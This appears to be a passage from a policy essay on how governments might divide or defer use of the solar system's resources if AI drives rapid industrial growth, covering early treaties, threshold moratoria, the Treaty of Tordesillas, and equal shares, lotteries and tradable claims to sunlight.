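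Governments might sign a treaty more readily if they doubt that space resources will be worth much. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries care little about gains in the distant future, so they may try to look cooperative by supporting rules that favour others. It adds that this may not hold in practice. Lunar mining was decades away at the time of the 1979 Moon Agreement, yet the biggest space powers did not join. A government that gave up rights it thought worthless might also want to renegotiate once it learned their value.

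Negotiators need a period when governments believe that space resources are worth competing for but don't yet know who will win them. A lunar factory that built a second factory would convince governments of the resources' value, but it would also show them who was winning. Progress in AI could provide the necessary period if it made an industrial explosion credible before anyone had industry on the Moon.

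### Jockeying for position

If governments come to see the solar system's resources as a prize, and expect to divide them in a few years according to bargaining power, each has a reason to spend those years gaining power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns in the space supplement to its scenario *AI 2040* that people who expect such a division would compete for advantage during the intelligence explosion when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

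A government might think almost any expense worthwhile if it could gain even 1% of the Sun's output by hoarding chips, cutting short AI safety tests or rushing equipment to the Moon. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that newly valuable resources would go to whoever is most willing to grab them, and that more careful countries would lower their own standards to keep up. Promising to divide the resources later would not relieve this pressure if the strongest party on signing day gets the most.

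Signing early helps because it fixes each side's share, so a side that later gains power does not get more. Temporary deals lose some of this benefit. Moorhouse notes that if both sides know the terms will soon expire, they may race for the best position in the next round of negotiations, and the original deal could break down.

Negotiators could also base the shares on something that nobody can increase in the meantime, such as population in a past year, or make them equal. Stronger parties would have to agree, and how much they would concede depends on how they value resources. Under Moorhouse's logarithmic values, a side would accept half even if it had a 92 percent chance of winning everything. Under square-root values, the limit is a 71 percent chance. If value is proportional to resources and a contest would destroy a tenth of them, the limit falls to 56 percent. The negotiators would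 then have to match the shares closely to each side's power, which would again give each side a reason to compete for power before the agreement.

The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related complaint about the scenario's rules for AI, under which a majority of countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", decides which training practices are too dangerous. The essay objects that real agreements limit what the parties may bargain over, and that states would hesitate to sign one that only helped the strong use force with better information. The same objection would apply to dividing the Sun by power, though that would at least avoid a fight.

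Moorhouse compares early deals to a thought experiment by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. The less the contenders know about their prospects, the more reason they have to choose terms that would suit them in any position. As they learn where they stand, the terms increasingly reflect who can threaten whom. Moorhouse grants that the veil is only partial here, because although the United States and China do not know which of them will win, both know that Kenya, for example, will not.

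### The line of 1494

Spain and Portugal once divided a new world in this way. Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493, and in May Pope Alexander VI granted Spain the lands beyond a north–south line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands. King John II of Portugal was dissatisfied. On 7 June 1494, 15 months after Columbus's return, the two crowns signed a treaty in Tordesillas, Spain, that moved the line to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde. *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* gives "peace and concord" as its purpose.

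Neither Spain nor Portugal knew what it was dividing. The negotiators had reports from only one voyage, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. According to the Habele Institute, the Portuguese court did not realize that a line farther west might cost it discoveries in Asia if the line were extended around the globe. Spain and Portugal later both claimed the Spice Islands and needed another treaty in 1529 to draw a line there. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* points out that they had not agreed on how to locate the first line, which required exact measurements of longitude. A treaty that divided sunlight would have the same defect if it did not specify how to measure shade.

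Rivals can settle enormous claims quickly and on very poor information, as Spain and Portugal did in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas. Their ignorance may even have helped. The treaty's new dividing line gave Portugal a claim to Brazil, and Spain might have resisted it harder if it had known how much land was at stake.

Tordesillas is weaker evidence that rivals will agree before the prize looks real, because Columbus had already returned with proof of land. Each side also had something to bargain with. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, Spain had the potential riches of the Americas and Portugal had the stronger navy. The equivalent in space would be talks held just after one country's lunar factory had copied itself, while a rival could still shoot down that country's rockets.

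The people already living in the Americas had no part in the talks, and the treaty ignored their borders. Other European powers had no part either, and King Francis I of France later demanded to see the will in which Adam had excluded him from a share. The line remained formally in force until 1750, when Spain and Portugal abandoned it and Spain accepted Portuguese expansion to the west.

Moorhouse's general argument for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. Dividing the solar system between the United States and China would displace nobody, but it would deprive all other countries, home to about four fifths of humanity, of the free access that the Outer Space Treaty promises them. They might still prefer two powers in space to one. Moorhouse argues that a single ruler could impose one set of values with no way out, while even two systems would allow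 comparison, competition and trade.

Some of the excluded countries could demand more than that, at least for now. MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential parts of the chip supply chain, which would give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion.

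## Moratoria and restrictions that start at a threshold

Governments that cannot agree on how to divide the solar system might still agree to postpone dividing it. A moratorium would leave the decision to people who know more about what the solar system contains. MacAskill's Forethought essay recommends temporary commitments on questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to answer, including how to use space resources. 80,000 Hours likewise suggests a period of reflection before anyone starts space projects that might be irreversible.

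### What governments could restrict

MacAskill lists four forms a restriction could take: an outright ban, a requirement to get approval from several countries, a non-binding agreement, and a widespread norm. He describes each briefly and mostly does not say who would decide or how the restriction would end.

A ban could cover certain types of resources, such as polar ice on the Moon, or certain quantities, such as anything above a set number of tonnes a year. He gives the example of a rule that would forbid any single country or company from harnessing most of the Sun's output this century. The signatories would set the limit once, and the ban would lapse in 2100. This limit is very loose. A year before reaching it, a company whose collectors doubled every year would have a quarter of the Sun's output, which is about 550 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Two companies could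 also split the Sun's entire output equally without breaking the rule.

Under an approval requirement, nobody could claim or use a resource until a group of states had agreed. The states could allow an ice mine and refuse a swarm of solar collectors without setting a fixed limit. A unanimity rule would let one hostile government block a harmless mine, while majority voting would let a large bloc approve its own projects and reject everyone else's. The requirement also would not expire on its own, so a state with a veto could make a temporary ban permanent.

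MacAskill's example of a non-binding agreement is the Artemis Accords. Each government decides for itself whether to join and can leave at any time, which helps explain why the Accords grew from eight signatories to 78 in six years. But the Accords favour extraction, so their growth is weak evidence that states would agree as readily to limit it. Norms are even less formal, since nobody enacts or repeals them, and they fade once a powerful country ignores them without suffering harm. They could still matter in the early years, when a company that wants to mine asteroids needs investors, customers and a launch licence.

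Any of these restrictions could apply to the number of objects people send into orbit, to resources farther out in the solar system, or to resources beyond it. A cap on objects in orbit would affect existing businesses. OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026) counts nearly 15,000 working satellites by mid-2026, and operators' filings and plans cover more than two million possible future ones. A ban on using asteroid metal would cost businesses almost nothing today, because none of them sell it.

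### A lower ceiling on growth

MacAskill also sees a moratorium as a way to limit the industrial explosion. He says that if countries agreed not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term, the level at which the explosion flattens out would fall by a factor of roughly a billion. That is roughly the ratio of the Sun's total output to the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

A moratorium that confined industry to the Earth would limit how large the economy could become, but would not slow its growth before it reached that limit. Energy use could still double about 13 times, or somewhat fewer if heat stopped growth first. At one doubling a year, the moratorium would hardly affect growth for most of a decade. It could keep one country from taking most of the Sun's energy, but it would not prevent the upheaval of an economy doubling every six months, a pace MacAskill calls highly destabilising.

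### Two triggers

A restriction could start immediately or only once some condition is met. MacAskill gives two examples of such "if... then" agreements, one that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion had begun and another that would take effect once the space economy had grown to 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. Governments that doubt the condition will ever be met might sign such an agreement more readily than an immediate ban, and mining companies could keep working in the meantime.

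An intelligence explosion would probably come before large-scale industry in space, so a restriction tied to it would take effect while the leading country still needed other countries' chips and customers. But somebody would have to decide that the explosion had begun. The evidence would be inside AI companies, and a government whose companies were far ahead would have a reason to keep quiet. The signatories could appoint a panel of experts to judge from AI tests, investment and growth statistics. The panel might declare an explosion that was not happening if it relied on a fixed test score. Waiting for conclusive evidence might make it too late to restrain the leader.

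A trigger based on the space economy would be easier for outsiders to observe, because rockets and factories are physical. It would come later, though, and the time left to respond would depend on how fast the industry was growing.

### How much warning a 1 percent trigger gives

To grow from 1 percent of the Earth's economy to parity with it, the space economy has to become a hundred times larger relative to the Earth's. The number of times the ratio between them must double is

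log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

If space industry doubles every six months and the Earth's economy doesn't grow, this takes about 3.3 years. If the Earth's economy doubles every two years, the ratio of space industry to the Earth's economy doubles only 1.5 times a year, and the warning lengthens to 4.4 years. If both grow equally fast, the ratio stays the same, so a space economy that starts below 1 percent of the Earth's never sets off the trigger, however large it becomes.

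The danger could arrive before the space industry is as large as the Earth's economy. Suppose the industry's owner also had a quarter of the Earth's economy, as the United States does. Its total output would match everyone else's combined once its space industry was half the size of the Earth's economy. The industry would reach that size 5.6 doublings after the trigger, or in 2.8 years if it doubled every six months.

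Some of the warning time would pass before the figures were published. The Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) gave its estimate for 2025 in July 2026, a year after the middle of the period it covers. If the space economy doubled every six months, it would quadruple during that lag. By the time a share of 1 percent was reported, the true share would be 4 percent, and 2.3 years would remain. Official statistics can be slower. The OECD's 2026 report used 2023 data to put the space sector's share of the US economy at 0.5 percent. A three-year lag would use up nearly all the warning time.

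MacAskill guesses that perhaps only a few years will pass between people realising that widespread space settlement is close and the settlement itself. Negotiations would probably take longer. The UN working group on space resources has been meeting since 2021, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that superintelligence might not speed up treaty-making much. The trigger would therefore have to bring finished rules into force automatically. If it only obliged states to start negotiating, the contest would probably be over before they reached an agreement.

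### The one-eighth limit

Elvis and Milligan (2019), an astrophysicist and a philosopher, propose a much later threshold in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* They argue that humanity should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. People could visit and study the other seven eighths but not use them as a resource. The limit covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets but not the Sun. It could lapse if humanity reached a stable economy or found a reliable way to stop growth whenever it chose.

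An industry that has used one eighth of a resource is three doublings from using all of it, because an eighth becomes a quarter, then a half, then the whole. Elvis and Milligan assume that use grows 3.5 percent a year, roughly the rate at which iron production has grown since the early Industrial Revolution, and so doubles every 20 years. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves, but they calculate that people would reach the one-eighth tripwire in about 400 years and then have only 60 years to stop growing. If use doubled every year, people would reach the tripwire in about 20 years and have three years to stop.

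Nobody knows which doubling time to plan for. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart in effect assumes five years, while a reader commenting on Stone's essay, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, works through a case with a doubling time of one month. The table shows how much warning each threshold gives, assuming the Earth's economy doesn't grow.

| Doubling time in space | From 1 percent of the Earth's economy to parity | From one eighth of the solar system's materials to all of them |
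|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 3 years |
| 5 years | 33 years | 15 years |
| 20 years | 133 years | 60 years |

Elvis and Milligan considered setting the tripwire at 1/16 or 1/32. They rejected both partly because small errors in the assumed growth rate compound over more doublings. After a century, an economy growing at 3.5 percent is about 60 percent larger than one growing at 3 percent. They also thought people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

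If use doubled every year, a tripwire set three doublings before exhaustion would leave only three years to halt the largest industry in history. Sixty years' warning would require a tripwire 60 doublings before exhaustion. Elvis and Milligan put the iron in the asteroid belt at about 10¹⁸ tonnes, so that tripwire would be at roughly one tonne. Going farther out adds little time. On their figures, the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, would allow about three more doublings, and the distant Oort cloud of comets another four. Together these would last about 140 years at 3.5 percent growth but only seven years with annual doublings.

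The one-eighth limit would also do little to stop one country from dominating the rest. Elvis and Milligan assign the eighth to humanity as a whole and do not divide it, so the first country to industrialize space could use all of it and leave none for anyone else. And because the limit applies to solid materials, it might leave sunlight open to whoever builds first. An eighth of Mercury, spread evenly over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, comes to about a kilogram per square metre, which might be enough for thin collectors to catch all the Sun's light.

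Elvis and Milligan want people to adopt the limit centuries before it would apply, because a restriction is easier to accept before anyone has invested in what it forbids. The same reasoning supports MacAskill's triggers.

### Routes into law

A multilateral treaty would bind the most countries. But 80,000 Hours warns that serious delays can require more agreement than is feasible, because companies want a share of a growing market and governments worry about losing reconnaissance or letting an adversary dominate space.

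The United States could adopt a restriction on its own. MacAskill thinks decisions by leading countries, especially the United States, could set precedents for everyone. Even without a treaty, conditions on US launch licences would apply to most of the mass sent to orbit, since SpaceX carried 81 percent of it in 2025. But US policy currently favours extraction, as the act of 2015 lets Americans own what they extract. China made 92 launch attempts in 2025, compared with 181 by the United States, according to the OECD. If Congress restricted US companies while China carried on, it would face pressure to change the law back.

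The easiest route would be to add small clauses to new space laws. MacAskill points out that the Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the others were an afterthought, although those in the solar system hold vastly more resources than the Moon. He suggests that any new national or international space law could make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such journeys only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill, who credits the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, thinks an advocate could get the clause adopted without much opposition.

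This clause deals with other stars, where nobody has a business to protect. The same design could work within the solar system. For example, a law on lunar mining could also forbid anyone to put more than a set area of solar collectors into orbit around the Sun without international agreement. Companies planning large solar arrays would probably object, but they would have less to lose now than after building them.

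As preparation, MacAskill also recommends explaining the intelligence explosion to space lawyers and establishing which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Public discussion of large-scale rules could give later negotiators a default to start from.

### What counts towards the threshold

A trigger works only if the parties agree on when they have reached it. Space Foundation puts the space economy at $686 billion in 2025, about 0.6 percent of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. It grew by 12 percent that year, and at that pace it could pass 1 percent by the mid-2030s without any factories beyond Earth. Products and services on Earth that rely on satellites, such as navigation apps and satellite television, bring in 70.9 percent of the commercial revenue. If the trigger were based on the space economy's share of the world economy, growth in these products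 and services could bring a ban on asteroid mining closer.

Whether the threshold has been passed depends on how the space economy is defined. Satellite services support about 18 percent of Britain's economy, according to the OECD, so by the widest definition Britain passed it long ago. If only goods made beyond Earth from materials found there count, the space economy is close to zero. A country that wanted to delay the ban would argue for this narrow definition against rivals who wanted a wider one.

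Revenue is also a poor measure of the danger. A lunar factory that uses everything it makes to build more factories could double ten times without adding to anyone's revenue. Negotiators could measure power use instead. One percent of the world's current energy use is about 170 gigawatts. A lunar industry that began with one gigawatt would reach this level after seven or eight doublings, and would match the world's current use after another 6.6.

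Elvis and Milligan face a similar problem in defining an eighth of the solar system. They would measure planets and large moons by surface area and most asteroids by mass. Light use in one place could offset heavy use in another, and mass from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double to encourage miners to go elsewhere. They admit that interested parties would try to skew the measures. Helium-3, a rare gas that some people hope to use as fusion fuel, lies near the surface, so its miners would want a limit by mass, which would let them strip a much larger area than a limit by surface area would.

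Elvis and Milligan accept such flaws because they prefer negotiation among many parties to a central authority over the solar system. They also want a survey of the solar system, but at the current rate of planetary missions it would take 130 years to visit each of the nearly 200 worlds that gravity has made round. If the tripwire were centuries away, people could speed up the survey and debate how to weight Ceres. But if resource use doubled every year, they might still be debating when it reached the tripwire, three years before the resources ran out.

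### Exemptions for science and defence

Most governments would want a moratorium to exempt science. Stone notes that there was little backlash when Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx missions assumed ownership of the asteroid material they collected. Samples that small threaten nobody, but engineers who test whether a machine can copy itself from lunar soil are also doing research. If a one-tonne machine succeeded and nobody stopped it, the machine and its copies would total about a million tonnes after 20 doublings. An exemption for anything with a scientific purpose would allow this experiment, so the drafters would do better to exempt a few tonnes of material per mission and exclude self-copying machines from the exemption.

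An exemption for defence would be harder to confine. The OECD reports that military programmes took 46.3 percent of US government spending on space in 2025, and that many programmes are classified or serve both civil and military purposes. Space Foundation reports that military space budgets worldwide could exceed $150 billion in fiscal year 2027, more than the $141 billion governments spent on civil and military space combined in 2025. An exempt military that built a fuel plant on the Moon, with solar arrays to run it and robots to repair it, would have much of what a space industry needs. The largest military powers would probably refuse to sign without an exemption, and even a narrow one would depend on monitoring that they might not allow.

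### What waiting would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, argues that reducing risk matters far more than saving time, because galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay would last years or decades. He was writing about settling the universe, but the Sun will also shine for about another five billion years, so a 20-year moratorium would forgo at most four billionths of its remaining light. From this very long-term point of view, the delay would be worthwhile if it made a war or a permanent monopoly even slightly less likely.

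Waiting might also lead to better decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, so that people could first use superintelligence to work out how to govern other star systems. A similar agreement could cover resources within the solar system, but the pressure to start using them would build much sooner.

People alive today might not accept Bostrom's comparison, because they would lose out from the delay and most of the benefit would go to others. They would also have to wait longer for self-sustaining settlements, which could help humanity recover from a catastrophe on Earth. A government could seek an exemption for settlements on these grounds, but a self-sustaining settlement needs mines, power and factories.

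A moratorium on space resources would also keep fast-growing industry on the Earth. If energy use doubled every year, after ten years it would equal about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If fusion plants supplied that energy, a simple calculation suggests their heat would warm the Earth by about six degrees Celsius. The same calculation gives about 25 degrees for half the sunlight. Solar farms on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would need enormous areas of land or sea. The moratorium would therefore do little harm in its first few years, but governments would eventually have to stop growth, damage the Earth or lift the ban, possibly by the tenth year.

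### The day the ban ends

Suppose a moratorium bans everyone from using lunar or asteroid material until 2040 but lets them build rockets and test robots. When it ends, each country sends up what it has prepared. If all their industries then double at the same rate, each keeps its starting share. A country that arrived with ten times as much equipment as its only rival would keep a 91 percent share, even though both started on the same day. If the first shipments matched the masses launched in 2025, SpaceX alone would have 81 percent.

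Small-scale mining would count as preparation too. Stone expects that successful asteroid miners would already have much of the infrastructure needed to expand quickly, so a ban that allowed small-scale mining would favour whoever had mined the most. A long ban could help weaker countries if they used the time to build rockets and robots faster than the leader did. The leader would therefore want a short ban or none.

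How the ban ended would affect how seriously each side negotiated over what followed. If it expired on a fixed date, even without an agreement on how to divide resources, the best-prepared country could gain by stalling until then. If it lasted until states agreed, countries with little hope of competing could gain by never agreeing. Negotiators could also limit preparation during the ban, but that would require capping launches, which would hold back ordinary satellite businesses. Or they could decide what each party would receive when the ban ended, but they would then have to agree on shares before it began.

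## Shares, lotteries and auctions

To decide during a moratorium what each party would receive when it ends, governments would first have to agree on what a share is and who may hold one. Dividing sunlight equally among people would give a very different result from dividing it equally among states, and auctioning it would give a different result again.

### Watts, tonnes and places

The table shows what each person would get if negotiators divided the solar system equally among nine billion people, slightly more than are alive today.

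| Resource | One nine-billionth of it |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 2,500 times the world's present energy use |
| Area for collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun | 4.7 million square kilometres, about half the area of the United States |
| Mercury | 37 billion tonnes |
| The Moon | 8 billion tonnes |
| The asteroid belt | about 270 million tonnes |

Sunlight is the easiest of these to share out because every watt is worth about as much as every other. A builder would rather have a tonne of metal from a small asteroid than a tonne of rock from deep inside Mercury, which nobody can reach without removing what lies above it. Areas in orbit are also unequal, because collectors close to the Sun catch more light and shade those farther out. A right to a number of watts avoids both problems, though somebody would still have to decide who may use the inner orbits.

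People given a share of sunlight would also need material to build collectors. If an eighth of Mercury is enough for a full set of collectors, each person would need about 4.7 billion tonnes. Dividing matter as well as light would give everyone the material to build their share.

Individual sites are the hardest resources to divide. The rim of Shackleton, a crater at the Moon's south pole, is about 66 kilometres around, so an equal division would give each person seven thousandths of a millimetre. Negotiators could draw lots for such a site, or lease it to the highest bidder and share the money.

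The Conversation's *All of humanity should share in the space mining boom* proposes sharing the money from space mining on the model of Alaska's Permanent Fund. The fund's income comes mainly from leases on oil fields, and it has paid Alaskans a dividend since 1982, worth $2,072 in 2015. An international body similar to the International Seabed Authority would collect and distribute the money from space mining. Paying everyone alive $2,072 a year would take about $17 trillion annually, around 25 times the revenue of today's space economy, so the first payments would be tiny. People would have a right to payments but would not own any piece of the Moon that they could sell to a mining company.

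### People, states and investors

Governments would care even more about who holds the shares. The table shows what percentage of the total four countries would each get under three rules. It uses approximate current figures for population and economic output, and the 193 member states of the United Nations.

| Country | Equal shares for people | Equal shares for states | Shares by economic output |
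|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 0.5 | 26 |
| China | 17 | 0.5 | 17 |
| India | 18 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001 | 0.5 | less than 0.0001 |

If every state got an equal share, Tuvalu would get more than 100,000 times as much sunlight per person as India. Equal shares for people look fairer, but they would give the United States 4 percent, less than a sixth of what it would get for its economy under the third rule. Whether it would accept that depends on how it values resources. Under Moorhouse's logarithmic values, it would prefer a guaranteed 4 percent to a contest if it put its chance of winning below about 65 percent. Under square-root values, it would do so only if it put that chance below 20 percent.

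Giving every person an equal share might still leave governments in control, because a government that taxed its citizens' claims heavily, or held them in trust, would in effect own them. The Sun would then be divided among governments by population, and China and India would together have more than a third of it.

A division by private wealth would be more unequal than any of these. *If stars were given out today* considers dividing the Milky Way's stars in proportion to net worth, which would give people one star for about every $4,500 they own. That implies total world wealth of about $450 trillion. Applied to the Sun alone, the same rule would give people roughly 850 gigawatts for every dollar they own, and nothing to those with no net worth. Elon Musk, who was worth $432 billion at the end of 2024, would receive about a tenth of a percent of the Sun's output, as much as 8.6 million people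 would get from an equal split.

### Renting out the Sun

*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), a short post that its author calls a sketch of a vague idea, explains how equal shares of sunlight might work. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, measured in watts. People could collect up to that amount without paying, but would have to rent anything more from people who are not using their shares.

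In the rental market, every owner lists a price in a database. When a company builds collectors beyond its entitlement, the state matches the company with the cheapest share still available and sends it a bill. In the post's example, the company has 30 days to pay $283, which goes to the owner of that share. If $283 were a month's rent, each dollar would buy raw sunlight containing about as much energy as humanity now uses in nine months.

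According to the post, such rents could do harm if they came too early. A company that collected even 10 percent of the Sun's unused light in 2026 would make whatever it sold extremely cheap, and a legal obstacle to doing so would hurt everyone. But the post's mechanism would keep early rents low. While collectors used a tenth of the Sun's output, nine shares in ten would be idle. Because the database always picks the cheapest shares, owners would have to undercut one another until the price was close to zero.

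Income from the Sun would therefore arrive late and then rise fast. If industry in space doubled every year, it would go from using a tenth of the sunlight to using all of it in about three years and four months. Anyone relying on rent to replace lost wages would need another income for decades before it arrived.

Cheap rents also mean that an equal split of ownership would do little to spread power. The founder of a space company could use 2,500 times as much energy as the whole world does now before using up her own free share. After that, she could rent a tenth of the Sun for very little. When rents rose, billions of people would have a legal right to payment from a company that already controlled most of the energy in the solar system.

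The scheme has a practical advantage over many taxes because solar collectors are difficult to hide. It also gives ordinary people a reason to want more collectors. But a solar company could abuse the scheme by hiring only people who agree to rent it their shares at a discount. One remedy discussed in the post is to let owners rent only to an anonymous next buyer, which would make such deals harder to arrange.

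An equal split does not by itself protect the light that reaches the Earth, so the post suggests heavy fees for blocking the Sun from an inhabited world. That light equals only about four people's shares. To keep the Sun's whole disc visible from the Earth, collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave a moving gap about 860,000 kilometres wide. The gap would take up only one part in 70,000 of the sphere around the Sun, or the shares of some 120,000 people.

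A commenter on the post would skip the rent and let people assign their shares directly to projects, such as making Mars habitable or sending a colony to Alpha Centauri. The commenter argues that nobody on Earth can use a share personally, while a few very large projects could use many. If 1 percent of people backed one project, it would have 1 percent of the Sun's output.

The reader concedes that this would lose many advantages of a market. A popular project could also waste its sunlight without learning what anyone else would have paid for it. Much would depend on whether people could change their minds. A project would have to keep their support if they could withdraw each month, but otherwise it might collect a hundred million shares permanently by paying only for a good advertising campaign.

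### Tickets for galaxies

The most detailed plan for distributing space resources is in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a story, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and then decide with its help how to settle the universe. The rules for space are in an epilogue and a supplement called the Space Governance Plan. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the team kept this material out of the main story because it feared that discussing which type of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

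The epilogue of *AI 2040* gives claims to people in general, who can trade them. Readers discussing it on the Alignment Forum call the claims "tickets" and value each at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe on average, which suggests some form of lottery. About 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way are within reach, so the average ticket would be worth two galaxies.

A lottery makes some sense for galaxies, since two strangers who each owned half of one would have to agree on how to run it. It makes little sense for sunlight, because someone whose utility is the square root of their resources would get only about a thirtieth as much expected utility from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand shares as from one certain share. Within the solar system, lotteries would be useful mainly for things nobody can split, such as the rim of Shackleton crater.

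An auction suits people who want different things, but its results depend on what they bid with. Suppose two countries bid for a polar crater and a metal-rich asteroid, and an agreement gives each 100 points to spend. The first values the crater at 80 points and the asteroid at 20, while the second values the crater at 30 and the asteroid at 70. If each took half of both sites, each would get something it values at 50 points. If both bid what the sites are worth to them, the first gets the crater, worth 80 points to it, and the second gets the asteroid, worth 70. But if they bid in dollars and the first country has ten times as many, it may win both. A money auction can still be fair if everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds, but only if the price is high.

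The plan sets aside a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. If 1 percent of humanity qualified and everyone shared the other nine tenths equally, each altruist would have about 12 times as much as anybody else. Such a large prize would attract many people who are good at looking altruistic. The judges could avoid this by counting only what people did before they heard of the prize, but then the prize would not encourage anyone to behave better. Supporters might still defend it as a way to give more of the resources to people who would use them for others.

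The supplement also considers releasing the resources in stages (a tenth at once, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium and so on), which would leave later generations something to decide, and imposing a waiting period before anyone may sell a claim. It describes the waiting period as somewhat paternalistic.

Some acts, including slavery and torture, remain forbidden everywhere, regardless of what people own. The supplement acknowledges that working out exactly what these bans cover "might take non-trivial reflection" by advanced AI, because someone would first have to settle which experiences count as bad. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that the two bans are far from enough, since religious and other fanatics would receive a large part of the universe. Another answered that people used to fight wars over religion and that agreeing to live and let live has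 worked better than most alternatives, and expected dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years. A third doubted that they would, because believers could order an AI to keep them and their descendants faithful, and others would copy them to prove their own loyalty.

This dispute is less alarming inside the solar system. Leaving a bad settlement near Mars would take months, and neighbours could see much of what happened there, whereas people in a bad settlement in another galaxy could not expect help for millions of years. The scenario is about the distant case, and its supplement, in a passage that Forethought quotes, suggests putting an enforcing AI on probes to other star systems. That rule would apply only beyond the solar system, so it would not restrain a factory on Mercury.

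A lottery for galaxies would also need an agreement about the solar system, because people would need its resources to reach them. If Stone is right that whoever controls most of the Sun's energy could hold back everyone else's ships, a ticket for a galaxy would be worth very little to someone without a secure right to enough sunlight, metal and launch capacity to get there.

### Whether people may sell

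Most of the disagreement about the epilogue is over letting people trade their claims. The epilogue acknowledges that some people buy up other people's galaxies, so wealth from before AGI becomes permanent ownership of much of the universe, and that others are left with little, although they are rich by the standards of 2026.

There is a strong case for letting people trade their shares. A retired teacher who wants a comfortable life on Earth has no use for 4.3 × 10¹⁶ watts. Bringing all of it to Earth would add a quarter to the energy the planet receives from the Sun and warm it by well over ten degrees Celsius. Someone who wants to build cities in orbit could use all of it, so both would be better off if he bought most of her share. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more generally that markets would continue to gather information, allocate goods efficiently and encourage innovation even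 after AI and space settlement had transformed the economy. Trade would also make the original division less critical. If negotiators gave too much weight to the Moon and too little to Mercury, some people would become richer than intended, but the sites could still end up with whoever had the best use for them.

Critics of the epilogue answer that people would be selling time to live. If people lived on as digital minds, someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. On this view, a person who sold her claim in the first year for a better house would have lost most of her life without understanding what she was giving up.

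The argument is stronger for galaxies than for the Sun. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and one equal share of sunlight would power two quadrillion brains until the Sun died. A person could sell nearly all of a share and still have plenty left. Making a small part of each claim unsaleable would be enough. A millionth of a share, for example, is 43 gigawatts, the output of about 40 large nuclear reactors.

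Making a small part of each share unsaleable would save people from destitution, but one buyer could still acquire almost all of the Sun. A sale may benefit both buyer and seller but harm others if it helps the buyer become strong enough to dominate everyone. A government can restrict such sales without believing that it knows the seller's interests better than she does.

Critics worry most about the precedent of Russian voucher privatization. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Most people sold cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry. The design in the epilogue also gives everyone a claim that they may then sell.

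The comparison is fair in that Russians had no good way of telling what a share in a smelter was worth, and people who received a billionth of anything in space would know even less. It is weaker in other respects. Many Russians sold because inflation had destroyed their savings and they needed to buy food. In the main story of *AI 2040*, according to *Introducing Plan A*, every citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, so nobody would have to sell to get by. A ban on selling vouchers also would not have stopped some of the most valuable Russian companies, including the oil company Yukos, from passing to new owners through the loans-for-shares auctions of 1995, in which the state pledged its own holdings to banks.

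A waiting period would have helped the Russians only if they had learned more in the meantime. It is also easy to evade. A buyer can pay today for a promise to hand over the claim on the first day the law allows, unless courts refuse to enforce such promises. If everyone's waiting period ended on the same day, billions of claims might come onto the market at once and push the price down. Staggering the end dates would avoid this.

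The more radical remedy is to make claims inalienable. Holders could not sell them, use them as collateral for a loan or lease them out for a thousand years. The law already treats some property this way. Americans cannot assign their future Social Security benefits, spendthrift clauses stop the beneficiaries of some trusts from signing away their income, and most countries ban the sale of organs. Supporters of inalienable claims think the resources would still be used, if only because owners could have them mined and the products sent home. As the teacher's example shows, this could work for metals but for only a small part of the energy.

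How much harm a ban on sales does depends on what the claim covers. A ban does little harm for sunlight, because watts are interchangeable. A company that loses one person's share at the end of the month can rent another, so it never needs to own any, although it risks having to pay a higher price. *Splitting the Sun Equally* already works much like this, since its market consists of rentals. But nobody would spend ten years mining a particular asteroid on a lease that the owner could end next month. Inalienable claims to particular sites would therefore need long leases, and a long enough lease is effectively a sale.

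Governments could also let people trade shares but limit how much anyone may own. If the limit were 1 percent of the Sun's output, a buyer could acquire up to 90 million people's shares. The limit would be hard to enforce, because one person could secretly control a hundred companies that together owned everything. A ban on all sales would be easier to police, because any transfer would be a breach.

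### What a claim would fetch

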